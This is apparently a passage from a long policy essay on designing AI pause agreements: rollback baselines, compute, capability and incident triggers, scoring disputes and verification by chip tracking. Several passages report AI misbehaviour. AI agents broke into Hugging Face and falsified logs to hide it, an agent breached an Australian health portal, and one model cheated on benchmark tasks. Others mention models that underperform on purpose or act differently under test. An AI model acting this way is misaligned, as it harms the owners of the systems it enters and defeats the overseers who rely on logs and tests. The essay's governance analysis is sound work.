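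It may be better to base the trigger on the total speed of AI progress, whatever its cause, because total speed is easier to measure and more closely tied to the danger. OpenAI's stated concern about the Critical threshold is that new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its oversight to identify them. Oversight would fall behind just as badly if the acceleration came from a large purchase of chips. The cause still matters for forecasting, because AI-driven progress can speed up further progress, while a company eventually runs out of money for chips.

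A minimum interval between steps would avoid the need for a reference rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable but wants laws with speed limits that prevent full self-improvement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities.

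Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would let a company start using a new model to develop its successor only about four times a year, compared with 26 times for a 14-day wait. The rule therefore has little effect while each generation takes many months, but a large effect if that time shrinks to a few weeks, which is when limiting the pace of development is most useful. A company could still use its previous model during the wait, and it could evade the rule by describing a new model as an update of the old one.

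### A fixed gap between leader and follower

Under a gap baseline, the leader may not get more than an agreed distance ahead of the next developer. If Alder exceeded that limit, it would have to wait until Birch had caught up enough to bring the gap back within it. This would reduce the danger that one company gains a decisive lead, and so remove much of Birch's reason to race.

The gap could be stated in months, as with Finke's seven-month American lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But the same number of months can correspond to very different gaps in capability. At the loss trend before 2026, six months corresponded to a difference of about 0.011. At the 2026 trend it corresponds to 0.078, almost as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the parties want the gap to stay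 constant in any useful sense, they should state it as a difference in measured capability.

A gap rule also gives each company some control over the other. Birch could hold Alder back by developing slowly or hiding its best model. Alder could raise its own limit by selling Birch chips or helping it train. The most serious defect is that the rule doesn't stop the two from advancing together. A seven-month limit allows any level of danger as long as both companies reach it within seven months of each other.

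The comparison could instead be between AI and people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would stop companies from advancing together indefinitely, because people improve slowly. The parties would have to decide whether to compare AI with an unaided person or with one who uses AI. If people's AI tools counted, the permitted level would keep rising.

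### A minimum breakout time

The Iran nuclear deal defined its baseline as a length of time. It aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, the American government estimated that Iran was two or three months away. Building the bomb itself would have taken longer. The year was meant to give other countries time to detect a breach and respond.

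Enriching uranium means raising the share of the isotope U-235, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent for weapons. Breakout time in years is roughly the separative work still needed divided by the amount the centrifuges can do in a year. The deal left Iran 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges for enrichment, each capable of about 0.9 units of separative work a year. Producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units if the discarded material still contains 0.3 per cent U-235, so Iran would have needed just over a year.

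In September 2026, a proposal for an AI pause applied the same idea to frontier models. The parties would permit a model only if a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to build dangerous AI, meaning AI that can fully automate its own improvement or enable attacks with biological weapons. This is longer than the standard for Iran because the estimate could be badly wrong. If the estimate were three years and the true time were a third of that, the parties would still have a year to respond.

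According to the proposal, each new AI model helps researchers build the next one, so the last steps to a dangerous model would be faster than the earlier ones. It contrasts this with uranium enrichment, which it describes as advancing evenly because having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half. Progress is even in the number of kilograms produced, but not in the level of enrichment. The table shows how much of the work is complete at different enrichment levels and how long the permitted centrifuges would need to finish 25 kg at 90 per cent, assuming enough starting material and no delay in reconnecting the machines.

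| Enrichment at the start | Share of the work already done | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | None | About 390 days |
| 3.67% (the deal's limit) | 64% | About 140 days |
| 20% | 90% | About 37 days |
| 60% | 98% | About 9 days |

Most of the work therefore comes well before weapons grade, because enrichment consists largely of removing the other isotope, U-238, which makes up most of natural uranium. The deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium partly for this reason. To finish in 140 days, Iran would have needed about 665 kg of uranium at 3.67 per cent, but the deal let it keep only about 200 kg. With that amount, it would have needed about ten months, plus the time to rearrange its centrifuges.

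Uranium is thus a better precedent for AI than the proposal suggests, because in both cases a rule that stops parties just below the dangerous level leaves very little time to respond. The remaining difference is that a better AI model can speed up research, while enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster.

Suppose a team needs 12 months to get from 40 to 60 per cent of the way to a dangerous model, eight months to get to 80 per cent, and a little over five to finish. Its breakout time is about 25 months from 40 per cent, 13 from 60 and five from 80. A standard requiring a breakout time of at least two years would then permit models only up to about 40 per cent. The parties could instead permit models up to 60 per cent and halve the number of chips anyone may own, if that doubled the time the team needed.

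One proposal, written in the belief that full self-improvement was only one or two years away, would require a rollback that deletes the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. It would also lower the permitted level, or the number of chips, if someone leaked a more efficient training method or released a model above the limit.

The idea addresses the danger more directly than the other baselines, but it is the hardest to measure. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and physicists knew how much work remained. Nobody knows what "60 per cent of the way" to a dangerous AI model means, and finding out by experiment would involve building one. Companies would therefore argue over forecasts. Experts commissioned by Alder and Birch could honestly disagree, with Alder's expert saying that Alder's model was three years from danger and Birch's saying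 that it was six months.

### The last model judged safe

A company whose newest model fails a test could go back to the last one that passed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act, has a related concept called the safe reference model, an earlier model whose risks the developer has good grounds to consider acceptable. If a new model is similarly safe or safer, the developer may do less testing. The code uses the reference model to reduce paperwork, but the same comparison could define what a company returns to after a tripwire is triggered.

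This baseline is practical because the earlier model already exists and customers already use it. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could continue to sell GPT-6 Astra. But Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had said in August that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. The last released model may therefore be safe only with filters and access restrictions, which should then form part of the baseline.

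The baseline can also rise through a chain of comparisons. Suppose each new model counts as similarly safe if it is no more than 5 per cent more capable than the reference, and then becomes the new reference. After ten models, the permitted level could rise by 63 per cent, although no single step looked important. The parties can prevent this by comparing every model with the original reference.

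A METR template for companies behind the frontier similarly uses a fixed date. It sets a cutoff for each listed benchmark, conservatively below the best results of early 2024, and a model must score under every cutoff to stay below the general capability threshold. The threshold doesn't move as the frontier advances, but a company could still stay below it by making its model do badly on the benchmarks.

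The last-safe-model baseline favours companies that test and release often, because they have a recent model to return to. A company that releases one model a year might have to go back a year. Companies could therefore release more often to limit how far they would have to revert, especially if each company judges whether its own models are safe.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Developers cannot recall model weights that others have downloaded, so no rollback can reduce available capability below that of the best openly released model. The September 2026 proposal estimated that open models were six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If that is right, an agreement to delete every closed model would reverse less than a year of progress, even if every company complied.

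Each new open model release also raises the floor. If the agreement binds only the companies with closed models, they could delete their best models and find eight months later that a developer outside the agreement had openly released an equivalent. The agreement would therefore have to stop new open releases as well.

Deleting a leading model can still do some good by slowing the developers behind it. A follower can catch up much more cheaply by training its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Deleting the better model would stop the follower from collecting new answers, but the follower may already have saved millions.

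Methods are harder to withdraw than models. Once a company publishes a way to train a model with a third of the compute, everybody can use it, and a compute cap set before publication permits stronger models than its drafters intended. People also remember unpublished methods, so an engineer who knows which of ten approaches worked can skip the other nine, at the same company or a new one. Even published loss figures give competitors some idea of how low a model's loss must be before it can do original mathematics.

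A developer that keeps its knowledge and chips can fairly easily reverse the deletion of a model. If Alder deletes the model it trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, it could train it again in about 87 days on the ten thousand chips in the earlier example. If its methods had become three times as efficient since the original training, retraining would take about 29 days. A rollback of models therefore needs to come with limits on chips, or Alder's breakout time will be little longer than a training run.

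The floor also gives a company that expects a rollback a perverse incentive to release its models' weights just before the agreement takes effect. The company would then have nothing left that the other parties could usefully ask it to delete. Its rivals would lose their private models, while everyone would keep the released ones. The parties should therefore agree to stop releasing weights before they discuss which models to delete.

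### Choosing a baseline

The table compares the six baselines.

| Baseline | Ease of measurement | Durability | Whom it favours | How a party could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the frontier | Moderate | Weak if later training continues | Leaders; followers if they may catch up | Rush a model or exploit the test |
| Compute cap | Good | Poor unless it falls | Efficient developers | Split runs or omit earlier work |
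| Earlier rate | Moderate for speed, poor for cause | Good, but danger still grows | Leaders | Choose a fast reference period |
| Leader–follower gap | Moderate | Poor, as both can advance | Followers | Hide a model or help a rival |
| Breakout time | Very poor | Good if parties can revise it | Parties far from danger | Commission favourable forecasts |
| Last safe model | Good for identity, poor for safety | Good if the reference is fixed | Frequent releasers | Approve models too easily |

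The baselines that are easiest to measure are mostly the weakest indicators of danger. A compute cap is the clearest example, since an inspector can add up operations without learning whether the resulting model is harmful. Breakout time is a more direct measure of danger, but it depends on forecasts. The Iran deal used breakout time to choose its limits but stated them in centrifuges, kilograms and levels of enrichment, so Iran could know what it was allowed to do without agreeing with anyone on how many months it was from a bomb.

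Alder and Birch could do the same by using their best estimate of breakout time to choose a compute cap, a limit on chips and a list of models to withdraw, and putting only those in the agreement. To allow for better algorithms, they could make the cap fall automatically by an agreed factor each year unless both companies voted to keep it. That would be a snapback toward restraint, since a deadlock would leave them with the stricter limit.

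Developers and states also need something to do in the first hours after an alarm, before anyone can recalculate a cap. Going back to a named model is the only one of the six options they could carry out that quickly. They should choose the model when they sign and keep the means to run it, because a company that has dismantled its old service will find it much harder to switch off the new one.

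## Which events in AI development can serve as triggers

Alder and Birch have to agree on what counts as a trigger, as well as on the baseline they return to afterward. A trigger could be a large training run, a test result, or a real incident such as a model breaking into a hospital's network. Alder knows about a large training run months before it produces a model that could be dangerous, whereas by the time an incident occurs, it may be too late to prevent the harm. But the earliest events also reveal the least about the danger, so the parties have to give up some accuracy to get more warning.

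### Compute

A compute trigger can be based on the total operations in a training run or on the operations a cluster of chips can perform each second. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often use thresholds of 10^25 operations for a run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

The cluster threshold would miss some clusters that could complete a run of 10^25 operations within a month. If clusters achieve 40 per cent of their nominal speed, one at the threshold could complete the run in about three days. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example have a tenth of the threshold speed, so they would not trigger it, yet they could complete the same run in 29 days. To catch every cluster that could do it within 90 days, the parties would need a threshold of about 3.2 × 10^18 operations a second, or some 3,200 chips. That would also catch many data centres that only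 run finished models for customers, so a cluster trigger is better suited to prompting an inquiry than to ordering a halt.

Chip suppliers and data-centre owners can see a cluster before training starts. Outsiders have more difficulty counting the operations in a run, because the records belong to the developer. The agreement also has to say when a run meets the trigger. If Alder must stop once the count passes 10^25, a planned run of 3 × 10^25 on ten thousand chips would end on day 29 of 87, leaving Alder with a partly trained model and a large bill. If the trigger depends on the planned size, Alder could announce a smaller run and extend it later. The agreement could sensibly use both, requiring advance notice of any run planned above the limit and a stop when the count reaches it.

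Operation counts also leave out the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so two clusters with the same nominal speed can differ in how much training they can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use memory speed and the connections between chips only in secondary checks, because these measures are too complex and variable for a clear trigger.

The main objection to compute triggers is that compute is a weak proxy for danger. A weather model and a hacking model that used the same number of operations would be treated the same, while a small model trained on carefully chosen biological data might never meet the trigger. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the proxy is indirect, but value compute triggers because they allow intervention before dangerous abilities emerge.

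Ordinary growth in computing power will also reach almost any fixed compute threshold before long. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. At that pace, developers would reach a threshold ten times the size of the largest existing training run in about 18 months. A compute trigger therefore works much like a calendar date. The parties can forecast roughly when they will have to act, which helps them plan, but they learn little about danger when the threshold is reached.

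### Capability

Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed a set of "tripwire capabilities", AI abilities that would justify costly safeguards because they could lead to catastrophe. Companies had already published similar thresholds without explaining how they had chosen them, and Karnofsky tried to supply that reasoning.

In Karnofsky's account, a good tripwire is based on a plausible threat that might arise fairly soon, and is described specifically enough for someone to design a test. The damage must also be very large. He looked for a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The safeguards must also be hard to put in place, since developers can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. Fraud falls short of these criteria because, even if a model were very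 good at it, banks would probably respond to the first cases by improving their defences before the losses became catastrophic.

Karnofsky's six candidates are the ability to:

- guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- help a state with moderate resources deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- make professional persuasion far more effective for the money spent
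- greatly strengthen the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
- automate or greatly accelerate AI research itself

The most fully worked-out trigger is a model's ability to help a non-expert make a weapon. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and a model could give everyone else the expert advice they lack. The Carnegie Endowment primer defines the capability as advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing the weapon. If a model has this capability, its developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

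Karnofsky then asks for a "limit eval", his term for the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In this case, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be of little use to a real terrorist, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks developers should then arguably assume there is a strong possibility that the model is dangerous.

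Limit evals are slow and costly, so developers also need cheaper tests. These can use any task that a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval. To find such tasks, researchers can run the experiment with a human expert in the model's place, advising novices over a chat service. The transcripts show where novices get stuck and what advice helps them, and testers can turn those moments into quick questions. For example, they could give a model a photograph of a novice's unfinished work and see whether it finds the mistake.

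A threshold still has to express "a substantial chance" as a number, which is difficult. Suppose Alder gives its model to 20 novices and only a search engine to another 20, and six in the first group succeed against two in the second. The model seems to have tripled the success rate, but if it gave no help and eight of the 40 novices would have succeeded anyway, a gap at least this large in favour of the first group would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Alder could call the result inconclusive while Birch called it alarming, unless they had agreed in advance on the size of the study and the level of proof.

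### Why the warning test comes before the danger

The primer recommends that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve, how often developers test them and how long the safeguards take to build.

Suppose models gain three points a month on some scale and become dangerous at 100. Suppose also that Alder tests every four months and needs six months to prepare its safeguards. A model just below the threshold at one test will have gained 12 points by the next, and 18 more by the time the safeguards are ready, so the threshold must be no higher than 70. Testing every month would let Alder raise the threshold to 79 and avoid up to three months of unnecessary restrictions. This assumes steady progress, and a sudden jump of 30 points would use up the whole buffer.

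A low threshold also means more false alarms. Suppose five models in every hundred have the dangerous capability. The cheap test catches all five, but 19 of the 95 harmless models also pass it, so a model that passes has only about a one in five chance of being dangerous. Halting all training on that evidence would be wasteful. A pass could instead require the developer to start preparing safeguards and run the limit eval, and to halt only if the model passes that too. Alder would then need to run the expensive limit eval on only 24 models instead of 100.

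Companies' own thresholds have been much less exact. Karnofsky quotes frameworks that the companies released between late 2023 and mid-2024. In these, Google's biological threshold referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's to access that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic harm. None of these phrases implies a particular success rate. The vagueness mattered little while models failed even easy tests, but it matters much more once they pass those and developers have to decide how hard the next tests should be.

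The choice of baseline can also change whether a model meets a trigger. In its 2023 wording, Anthropic measured the added risk against what people could then learn from sources such as search engines and textbooks. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework still tests whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, but compares that help with the tools available in 2021. A fixed year is the better choice because, if the baseline included each previous model, a developer could release ten slightly more helpful models without any of them adding much. For AI research, OpenAI compares the rate of progress with that of 2024.

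Frameworks also differ in what they require once a model reaches a threshold. Google's 2024 framework, as the primer describes it, allowed the company either to pause development or deployment or to add other measures, such as more precise warning tests. More testing is a reasonable response when the first test is easy to run but gives many false alarms. But without a deadline, a developer could keep commissioning better tests while continuing to train the model.

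### Incidents

An incident trigger is based on something a model has done, so nobody needs to predict from a test what it might do. The incident still has to be defined, and governments have barely begun to do that.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Officials had held a first dialogue shortly before, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement also does not seem to promise any restraint. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting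 on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). An incident would therefore probably lead the two governments to communicate but not to pause AI development.

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely threshold was an autonomous AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks. She thought both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command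 systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Two incidents from 2026 show how much the choice of threshold matters. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's threshold would probably cover the first incident but not the second, because the portal was in neither country. Chan's might cover neither incident, unless investigators found serious harm.

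However, both incidents seem important as signs of danger. An agent that can enter an Australian government system without permission can probably enter an American or Chinese one, and an agent that falsifies logs may escape detection next time. If Alder and Birch wanted incidents to trigger a pause, they should give more weight to what the model did and how well it did it than to where it happened or how much harm followed. This would produce more alarms. Agents may fairly often stray into systems where they don't belong, and officials who receive notices every day may stop reading them carefully.

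Governments also depend on others to discover incidents. The victim may notice an intrusion without knowing that an AI model was responsible. The developer has records of what its agents did but may not know that they reached a real system. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. Without the domestic rules, the American government could in good faith report no incidents because companies had not disclosed any to it.

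Reporting also has drawbacks for whoever does it. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a network could help the other country do the same, and Triolo thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. If a report also led to a halt, companies would have a strong reason not to look hard for incidents. One remedy is to impose a longer halt for incidents that a company conceals than for those it reports promptly.

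The channel may be most useful for preventing a state from dropping its commitments because it mistakes an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that a rogue agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The victim could treat the intrusion as a reason for restraint or as a hostile act that releases it from its promises. A quick and credible explanation could decide which response it chooses. But a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the explanation would need evidence such as the agent's logs.

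The November meetings did not settle the definition, at least in public. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the main AI result Bessent announced was the unwritten understanding on human control of military AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first is much broader than the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. A breach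 of this understanding would therefore be hard to use as a trigger.

The US–China AI dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days earlier, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an outcome of the meeting or a definition of an incident.

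Experts told VOA that the round could succeed without a sweeping agreement, for instance if the governments began by exchanging information about recent incidents. This could be a practical way to find a threshold. Each government could review the Hugging Face and Australian cases and tell the other whether it would have wanted a notice, and at what stage. They would probably agree more easily on ten real cases than on an abstract definition of "serious".

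### How measurement can change the answer

A numerical threshold removes much of the argument over wording, but it can leave an equally large argument over scoring. In June 2026 METR published an estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of its tasks. Cheating here means getting credit without doing the intended work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

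Suppose Alder and Birch had agreed to pause when a model's time horizon reached 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met the trigger under the first scoring rule, which gives 11.3 hours, but would have met it under the other two, which give 71 and 270 hours. If time horizons double every four months, an increase from 11.3 to 71 hours takes about 11 months, and an increase from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 18 months. The company that had to stop would therefore have good reason to look for wording in the agreement that supported using the first rule.

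Even the lowest figure does not rule out a true value above 24 hours, because its uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. If this was the usual 95 per cent interval, the chance that the true value exceeded 24 hours was very roughly one in eight. The highest figure, 270 hours, is also uncertain because it probably relies heavily on extrapolation from shorter tasks. A 270-hour task would take a skilled person almost seven working weeks, and few testers have many tasks of that length.

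It isn't obvious how to score a model that cheats on a task. The model may have been unable to do the task, or it may have been able to but found an easier way to get the credit. Counting cheating as failure is fair for measuring how much useful work a model will do. But if the score is used as a danger trigger, the more a model cheats, the lower its measured ability will be and the less likely it is to cause a pause. It may be better to count cheating as failure when measuring the time horizon and make frequent cheating a separate trigger.

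The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. It gives the model tasks, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a benchmark of interactive puzzles with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. A trigger set at 80 per cent would have been met with the second harness but not the first.

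The standard harness is better for comparing companies, since it treats every model alike. For a danger trigger, the higher score seems more relevant, because people who use or steal a model will give it the best software they can find. Alder and Birch should therefore allow the developer and an outside tester each to choose a harness and count the higher score. This would still miss any improvement that someone discovers after the test, so a model below the threshold in March might be above it in June without further training.

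Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. In METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of the interval was about 3.5 times the central figure. To be reasonably confident that a model's true time horizon was under 24 hours, Alder and Birch would have to set the trigger at a central estimate of about 6.8 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have met that trigger under every scoring rule. The drawback is that some models would cause a pause even though their true time horizon was well below 24 hours.

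However, a margin is a poor way to handle a disagreement over scoring rules. The highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest, so a margin wide enough to cover the choice of rule would lower the threshold from 24 hours to about one, and too many harmless models would meet it. Alder and Birch would do much better to choose a rule and keep the margin for errors they can't remove.

They could also combine several indicators. Suppose each of three tests catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5 per cent of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. The table gives the results for different ways of combining the tests.

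| Rule for meeting the trigger | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 99% | 14% |
| At least two of the three | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three is better than a single test on both counts. The extra burden is mostly the time and money needed to design and run three tests for every model. But errors are rarely independent in practice. If all three tests use the same weak harness, or if the model deliberately does badly, they will all miss the danger. The parties should therefore choose indicators that fail for different reasons, such as a laboratory study, the number of operations used in training and a record of incidents. They should not require all of them where the danger is great, because a developer could then avoid a pause by defeating just one.

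Another remedy is a "cannot rule out" standard, under which a model meets the trigger unless its developer can show that it lacks the dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI used this wording about GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack abilities. The standard suits current tests, which are better at giving reassurance than at proving danger. It also gives developers a reason to build good tests, because they can't clear a model with poor ones.

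The disadvantage is that developers may eventually be unable to rule out much. Once a model passes the cheap tests, only limit evals can clear it, and if it passes those too, no test can. The trigger would then depend more on what testers don't know than on what the model can do. This may be acceptable for a short pause while testers prepare better tests, but it is a weak basis for a permanent one.

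The "cannot rule out" standard is much more dangerous in a clause that releases a party from restraint. Cedar publishes nothing, so Birch could almost never rule out that Cedar had trained a model above the limit. If that were enough to release Birch, the agreement would hardly bind it. Alder and Birch could set a low standard of proof for pausing and a high one for resuming in response to someone else's conduct, since a mistaken pause is usually easier to correct than a mistaken resumption.

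Finally, the parties can specify the test protocol in the agreement. For a time horizon, the protocol should specify the set of tasks, the success rate, the harness, the number of attempts, the computing allowed for each attempt, and how cheating is treated. It should also specify whether the central estimate or one end of the interval must reach the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol would have met a 24-hour trigger based on the upper end, even at METR's lowest estimate, but would have fallen far short of one based on the lower end.

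A detailed protocol also has drawbacks. Developers can train their models on similar tasks, which raises scores without making the models more dangerous, or make a model do badly on just the listed tasks. Keeping the tasks secret from developers reduces both problems but makes it harder for a developer to challenge a mistaken result. A fixed protocol also becomes outdated as new harnesses appear and models begin to pass every task. Someone must therefore have the power to update it, and should do so on a schedule, before anyone knows the next model's score. If Alder could propose a new scoring rule after seeing its model reach 25 hours, it would probably find good technical reasons for a rule that gave 23.

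## How others could verify a trigger and a reversion

Even with a carefully written test protocol, Birch has only Alder's word for the result. If Alder announces that its model has met the trigger and asks both companies to halt, Birch may suspect a trick to slow down a rival. Birch may also suspect Alder of hiding that its model met the trigger if Alder announces nothing. Once a halt begins, Birch will also want to know that Alder has stopped training, or has deleted the models it promised to delete.

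An announced pass is the easiest of these to check, because Alder wants Birch to believe it and can repeat the test in front of Birch's experts. The experts need to know that Alder is testing the right model, and Alder doesn't want them to leave with a copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip. These could run only code that both sides have approved, without giving either side the other's secrets. Existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and running a test securely doesn't make its results more accurate.

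A hidden pass is much harder to rule out. Birch can't test a model it doesn't know about, so it has to look for the chips, computing time and people Alder would have needed to build one.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Such buildings may be hard to find, and a developer can spread a training run over many sites, whereas few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. States could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

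A chip could also help verify its own location by answering messages from servers around the world. The delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This exposes much less than a visit. But the chip has to sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

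The first count is the weak point, as it was with Soviet tanks and North Korean plutonium. Inspectors can compare it with factory records, but even a small discrepancy matters. Suppose the records show that a country received a million chips of the kind in the earlier example, and inspectors find 970,000. Some of the missing 30,000 have probably broken down, but if all of them still worked and were connected, they could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about ten days. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose recording every transfer of a chip from the factory onwards and requiring sellers to check their customers.

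### Accounting for what the chips did

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the chips are being used for. Data centres could log their work and show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting and warn that the argument is difficult to make. The difficulty grows with the number of chips. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days. A company with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year, so it must account for about 92 per cent of them to rule out a hidden run. A country with a million chips must account for more than 99.9 per cent.

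Inspectors could check the register by re-running a random sample of the declared work. If the company hid a run behind false entries covering 8 per cent of its chip time, 30 random checks would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. For the country, where the same run takes up only 0.08 per cent of chip time, inspectors would need more than 3,000 checks to have the same chance. They would also need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the work, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve.

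It may be easier to make most of the chips unsuitable for large training runs. Large-scale training usually requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange adjustments to the model's weights, while a chip used to answer customers sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. On its own, such a group would need more than six years for a run of 10^25 operations. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, one full exchange of adjustments is two terabytes. A connection of 10 megabytes a second could carry thousands of pages of text each second, but that exchange would take more than two days.

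Limiting communication over network cables seems the most promising of Scher and Thiergart's technical ideas, because inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the limit might have to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart also describe secure processors that would sit beside each chip and compare its memory with the declared work. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research when they wrote.

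Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring must continue during training, because the developer may already have copied the model by the time an inspector finds a completed run. But continuous records expose more information. Even totals without details could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

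Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which increases doubt about its compliance and leads its rival to demand more access. Better analysis makes cheating easier to catch but also each disclosure more dangerous. He proposes letting the inspected party check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of sensitive information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

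### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

A company can falsify a register more easily than keep every employee quiet. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and these can cover almost anything, including a concealed test result or a hidden copy of a model. Suppose 50 people know about a secret training run and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only ten people know.

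The estimate depends heavily on whether employees feel safe. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, if fear cut each person's chance of reporting from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance that any of the 50 would come forward would drop to about 22 per cent.

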